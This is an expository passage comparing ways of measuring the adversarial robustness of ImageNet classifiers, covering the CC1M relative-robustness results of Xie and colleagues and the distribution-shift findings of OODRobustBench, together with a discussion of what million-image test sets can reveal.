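Xie and colleagues measured the distances between the outputs of CLIP so that they would reflect the pictures' content. CLIP is a network that turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers, and it gives similar lists to pictures with similar content. They calculated the LID of every remaining picture and kept the million pictures whose LIDs were closest to the median. CC1M is therefore a selection of typical web pictures rather than a random sample of CC3M.

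### Robustness without labels

CC3M's images have captions but no ImageNet labels, and many don't belong to any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A photograph of a politician at a podium has no correct label if there is no class for people, but the model still has to assign it one, perhaps "microphone". Nobody can calculate robust accuracy without correct labels.

Xie and colleagues replace the correct class with the model's own prediction for the unaltered picture. Their measure, relative robustness, is the share of pictures for which the prediction stays the same under attack:

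$$\text{relative robustness} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}(x'_i) = \hat{y}(x_i)\big]$$

Here $\hat{y}(x)$ is the predicted class, $x'_i$ is the attacked version of picture $x_i$, and the bracket equals 1 if the two predictions agree and 0 otherwise. An invented test with ten labelled pictures might give these results.

| Number of pictures | Original prediction | Prediction under attack | Counts towards robust accuracy | Counts towards relative robustness |
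|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Right | Unchanged | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Right | Changed | No | No |
| 1 | Wrong | Unchanged | No | Yes |
| 1 | Wrong | Changed | No | No |

Robust accuracy is 50% and relative robustness is 60%. On the same adversarial images, relative robustness can't be lower than robust accuracy, because it also counts wrong predictions that don't change. Even a model that answers "microphone" for every image has a relative robustness of 100%.

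### The results on ImageNet and CC1M

The five models came from the top of the ImageNet leaderboard. Under PMA with 100 steps, their relative robustness was above 59% on ImageNet and below 19% on CC1M, and they ranked differently on the two datasets. Relative robustness on CC1M was 3.56 to 11.86 percentage points higher under PGD with cross-entropy (PGD-CE) than under PMA.

Xie and colleagues compared AutoAttack with the single attacks on a random subset of 10,000 pictures from CC1M because they estimated that running AutoAttack on the whole dataset would take several months. In the table, the first column of figures is robust accuracy on ImageNet and the other three are relative robustness on the subset, all in percent. ConvStem is a modified first stage made of several convolutions.

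| Model | ImageNet, AutoAttack | CC1M, PGD-CE | CC1M, PMA | CC1M, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed classifier (MixedNUTS) | 58.31 | 29.46 | 17.40 | 16.64 |
| Swin-L | 57.26 | 20.66 | 16.54 | 16.30 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 56.42 | 20.26 | 16.92 | 16.78 |
| ConvNeXt-L with ConvStem | 55.86 | 22.76 | 18.00 | 17.58 |
| Swin-B | 54.30 | 22.24 | 16.64 | 16.54 |

The gap between PGD-CE and AutoAttack is larger on CC1M than on ImageNet. It is 3.5 to 5.7 points for the four ordinary models and 12.8 for the mixed classifier, compared with 2.0 to 3.0 and 9.2 points of robust accuracy on ImageNet. The gap is also much larger in proportion, since few predictions on CC1M withstand attack. PGD-CE's robustness estimates there are 21% to 34% higher than AutoAttack's for the four ordinary models and 77% higher for the mixed classifier, compared with 3.5% to 5.5% and 16% on ImageNet.

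PMA stays close to AutoAttack, at 0.10 to 0.76 points above it. A better single attack therefore still closes most of the gap with AutoAttack on unfamiliar images, though slightly less of it than on ImageNet.

Cross-entropy may do worse on CC1M because the model often has no good class to assign. It then spreads its probability over many classes, so the attack pushes toward many classes at once. Nobody has tested this explanation.

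### More pictures or different pictures

The larger number of pictures did not cause the fall from ImageNet, because relative robustness under PMA was already between 16.54% and 18.00% on a random subset of 10,000. If a million pictures were needed to reveal the models' weakness, the subset's figures should have been close to ImageNet's. At 16.54%, the standard error for 10,000 pictures is about 0.4 points, far less than the fall of more than 40 points.

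(All but one of the 45 published subset figures are multiples of 0.02 points, as they would be with 5,000 pictures. If Xie and colleagues actually used 5,000, the standard error is about 0.5 points, which makes no difference to the argument.)

PMA's advantage over PGD-CE also covered a similar range on both sets, from 3.34 to 12.06 points on the subset and from 3.56 to 11.86 points on the full set.

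The change of measure can't explain the fall either, since both figures are for relative robustness, so the remaining explanation is the difference in the pictures. Each ImageNet photograph has a label from the 1,000 classes that the models learned, whereas CC1M contains captioned pictures from the web, which may show none of these classes. In that case, the model's first choice may have only a small lead over its second. The first logit leads by 2.77 when the top two classes have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.05, but by only 0.18 when the probabilities are 0.12 and 0.10. A much smaller change to the picture may then be enough to reverse the order.

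The ImageNet results give this inference some indirect support. Swin-B classifies 76.22% of unaltered images correctly and has the lowest robust accuracy of the five models, 54.41% under PMA, so about 71% of its correct predictions survive the attack. If its relative robustness is the one just above 59%, only about a fifth of its wrong predictions survive, which is close to the 16.64% of all its predictions that survive on the CC1M subset. Its predictions on CC1M images would then be about as easy to change as its mistakes on ImageNet.

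Xie and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch between the two collections and address it with a further test that doesn't use ImageNet's classes. For each CC1M picture, CLIP had to choose the picture's own caption from a batch of 32. It chose correctly for 73.74% of unaltered pictures.

| Perturbation budget | PGD-CE (%) | PMA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 26.22 | 21.16 |
| 2/255 | 13.12 | 9.40 |
| 3/255 | 7.42 | 5.45 |

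PMA was again the strongest of the eight single attacks, although it led the next best by only 0.05 to 0.16 points. The test shows that PMA's advantage over PGD-CE doesn't depend on ImageNet's classes, but it doesn't explain why the ImageNet models did so badly on CC1M. Standard CLIP has no adversarial training, so one would expect its accuracy under attack to collapse on almost any pictures. A more direct test would use the captions to find CC1M pictures that show an ImageNet class, then measure the five models' relative robustness on those alone.

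### Changing the pictures but keeping the labels

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, avoid the problem of missing classes. They change the kind of picture but use only classes the models have learned, so they can still measure robust accuracy. For ImageNet, they use four other collections:

- ImageNet-V2, newly collected photographs of the same 1,000 classes
- ImageNet-A, photographs chosen because a group of ordinary networks misclassified them
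- ImageNet-R, drawings and other artistic versions of the objects
- ObjectNet, photographs with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints

They also corrupt the original test images in 15 ways, including noise, blur, fog and compression, each at five levels of severity. A model's score is the average of two figures, one for the four collections and one for the 75 corrupted sets. They test at most 5,000 images from each collection.

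AutoAttack would take too long to run once on the original pictures and 79 times on changed ones. Li and colleagues instead use MM5, an attack about 32 times faster. On the original test pictures, its robust accuracies differ from AutoAttack's by 0.16 points on average. On ten models, they were also within 0.4 points of AutoAttack's on the changed pictures.

Their results include four of the five models from the CC1M test. The figures are percentages, and "shifted" means the average over the changed pictures.

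| Model | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, shifted | Robust accuracy, ImageNet | Robust accuracy, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 78.92 | 45.84 | 59.82 | 23.59 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.02 | 44.74 | 58.76 | 23.35 |
| ConvNeXt-L with ConvStem | 77.00 | 44.05 | 57.82 | 23.09 |
| Swin-B | 76.16 | 42.58 | 56.26 | 21.45 |

Swin-L loses 36 points of robust accuracy, although each collection contributes at most 5,000 images. Changing the kind of image can therefore lower robust accuracy almost as much as testing on CC1M does, even without a large test set.

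Swin-L does worse on the shifted pictures partly because it classifies far fewer of them correctly even without an attack. Its correct answers are also easier to break, with about 51% surviving the attack, compared with about 76% on ImageNet. Having a class that fits the picture doesn't fully protect a prediction, but 51% is still far above the roughly 17% that survives on CC1M.

Distribution shift can narrow or widen the gap between attacks, depending on the measure. Li and colleagues compared 100-step PGD with AutoAttack on five ImageNet models. The gap in robust accuracy was 3.3 to 4.5 points on the original pictures and only 1.5 to 2.3 points on the shifted ones. The smaller gap makes sense because robust accuracy leaves out every picture the model gets wrong before the attack, so few shifted pictures remain on which the two attacks could disagree. On CC1M, the gap grew under relative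 robustness, which includes every picture. PGD's error also grew on the ImageNet models when measured as a proportion of the AutoAttack result, from 7–18% to 13–27%.

### How far the original test predicts the rest

Across the 56 ImageNet models that Li and colleagues tested, robust accuracy fell by an average of 27 points on shifted images, compared with 18 points for CIFAR-10 models with a per-pixel budget. Under most kinds of shift, robust accuracy on the shifted images rises almost linearly with robust accuracy on the originals. A leaderboard result is therefore useful beyond its own test set, at least for telling good models from poor ones.

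Li and colleagues extend these lines to predict that an ImageNet model with 100% robust accuracy on the original pictures would have only 43% on the shifted ones. This is a long extrapolation, since the best model they tested had about 60%. They also observe that the most robust models lose the most percentage points. For example, their best CIFAR-10 model falls from 70.7% to 40.1%, and a much weaker one from 43.3% to 25.0%, when they average over changed pictures and unfamiliar attacks. But the two losses are almost the same in proportion, at 43% and 42%.

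The straight line fits less well for some kinds of change, including fog, noise and contrast, and the fit on these is even worse when only the better models are compared. One CIFAR-10 network trained with HAT lost 46 points of robust accuracy under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9. Three other networks trained with the same method showed no such drop. A user could not have predicted the drop from the first network's result on the original test set, where it ranked 22nd.

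Li and colleagues also tested attacks the models had not met in training, such as larger budgets, colour changes and slight warping. Three training methods did 9 to 16 points better than the straight line predicted, and the researchers consider them promising. Weak attacks may explain some of this. One of the three is the mixed classifier based on adaptive smoothing, whose robustness PGD-CE overstates more than usual. For another, MMA, MM5 gave a figure somewhat above AutoAttack's, so the researchers replaced MM5 with a stronger version. The colour and warping tests each use a single gradient attack, and an ensemble might remove some of the three methods' apparent advantage.

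*CNS-Bench* (2025) increases one kind of image change step by step, without an attacker, and records when each model first fails. The models' ranking stays the same as pictures become more like cartoons. As pictures become more like paintings, a vision transformer leads at first but falls behind when the change is large. Which model looks best can therefore depend on the strength of the change, even when the kind of change is the same.

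### What a million pictures can show

A larger test set reduces sampling error. On the CC1M subset, ConvNeXt-L leads Swin-L by 0.38 points under PMA. If the two results came from separate samples of 10,000 images, the standard error of that lead would be about 0.5 points, so the order could be due to chance. With samples of a million, the standard error would be about 0.05 points, and the same lead would be convincing. Changes in rank on the full set are therefore better evidence than those on the subset, where most models are within half a point of one another.

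A million images also make it possible to measure robustness on small groups of pictures. If one picture in a thousand shows a certain subject, a sample of 10,000 contains about ten of them. With relative robustness around 17%, the standard error for ten pictures is about 12 points, which is too large to be useful. A million pictures would contain about 1,000 of them, with a standard error of 1.2 points. CC1M has no class labels, but evaluators could find these pictures by searching its captions.

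A third use of a million images is to find rare failures. Suppose a model makes a particular mistake on one picture in 100,000. A sample of 10,000 has about a 10% chance of containing such a picture, while a million pictures are almost certain to contain at least one. Larger samples would also help researchers study pictures that only one attack can break, which are the interesting cases for comparing attacks. In the 17-attack sequence on CIFAR-10, the last twelve attacks together broke at most five additional pictures on any ordinary model, too few to learn what those pictures have in common. At the same rate, a million pictures would provide up to about 500.

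CC1M is not ideal for finding rare failures, because the LID filter removed the most unusual pictures, and these may be the ones on which such failures occur. A random sample of CC3M, without the dead links and icons, would be better.

As sampling error shrinks, the attack's own error matters more. The mixed classifier ranks second on the subset under PMA and third under AutoAttack, because PMA overstates its robustness more than it overstates the other models'. Under PGD-CE it ranks first, almost seven points ahead of the next model. That lead would still be wrong if PGD-CE were run on all million images, even though its standard error would fall to about 0.06 points.
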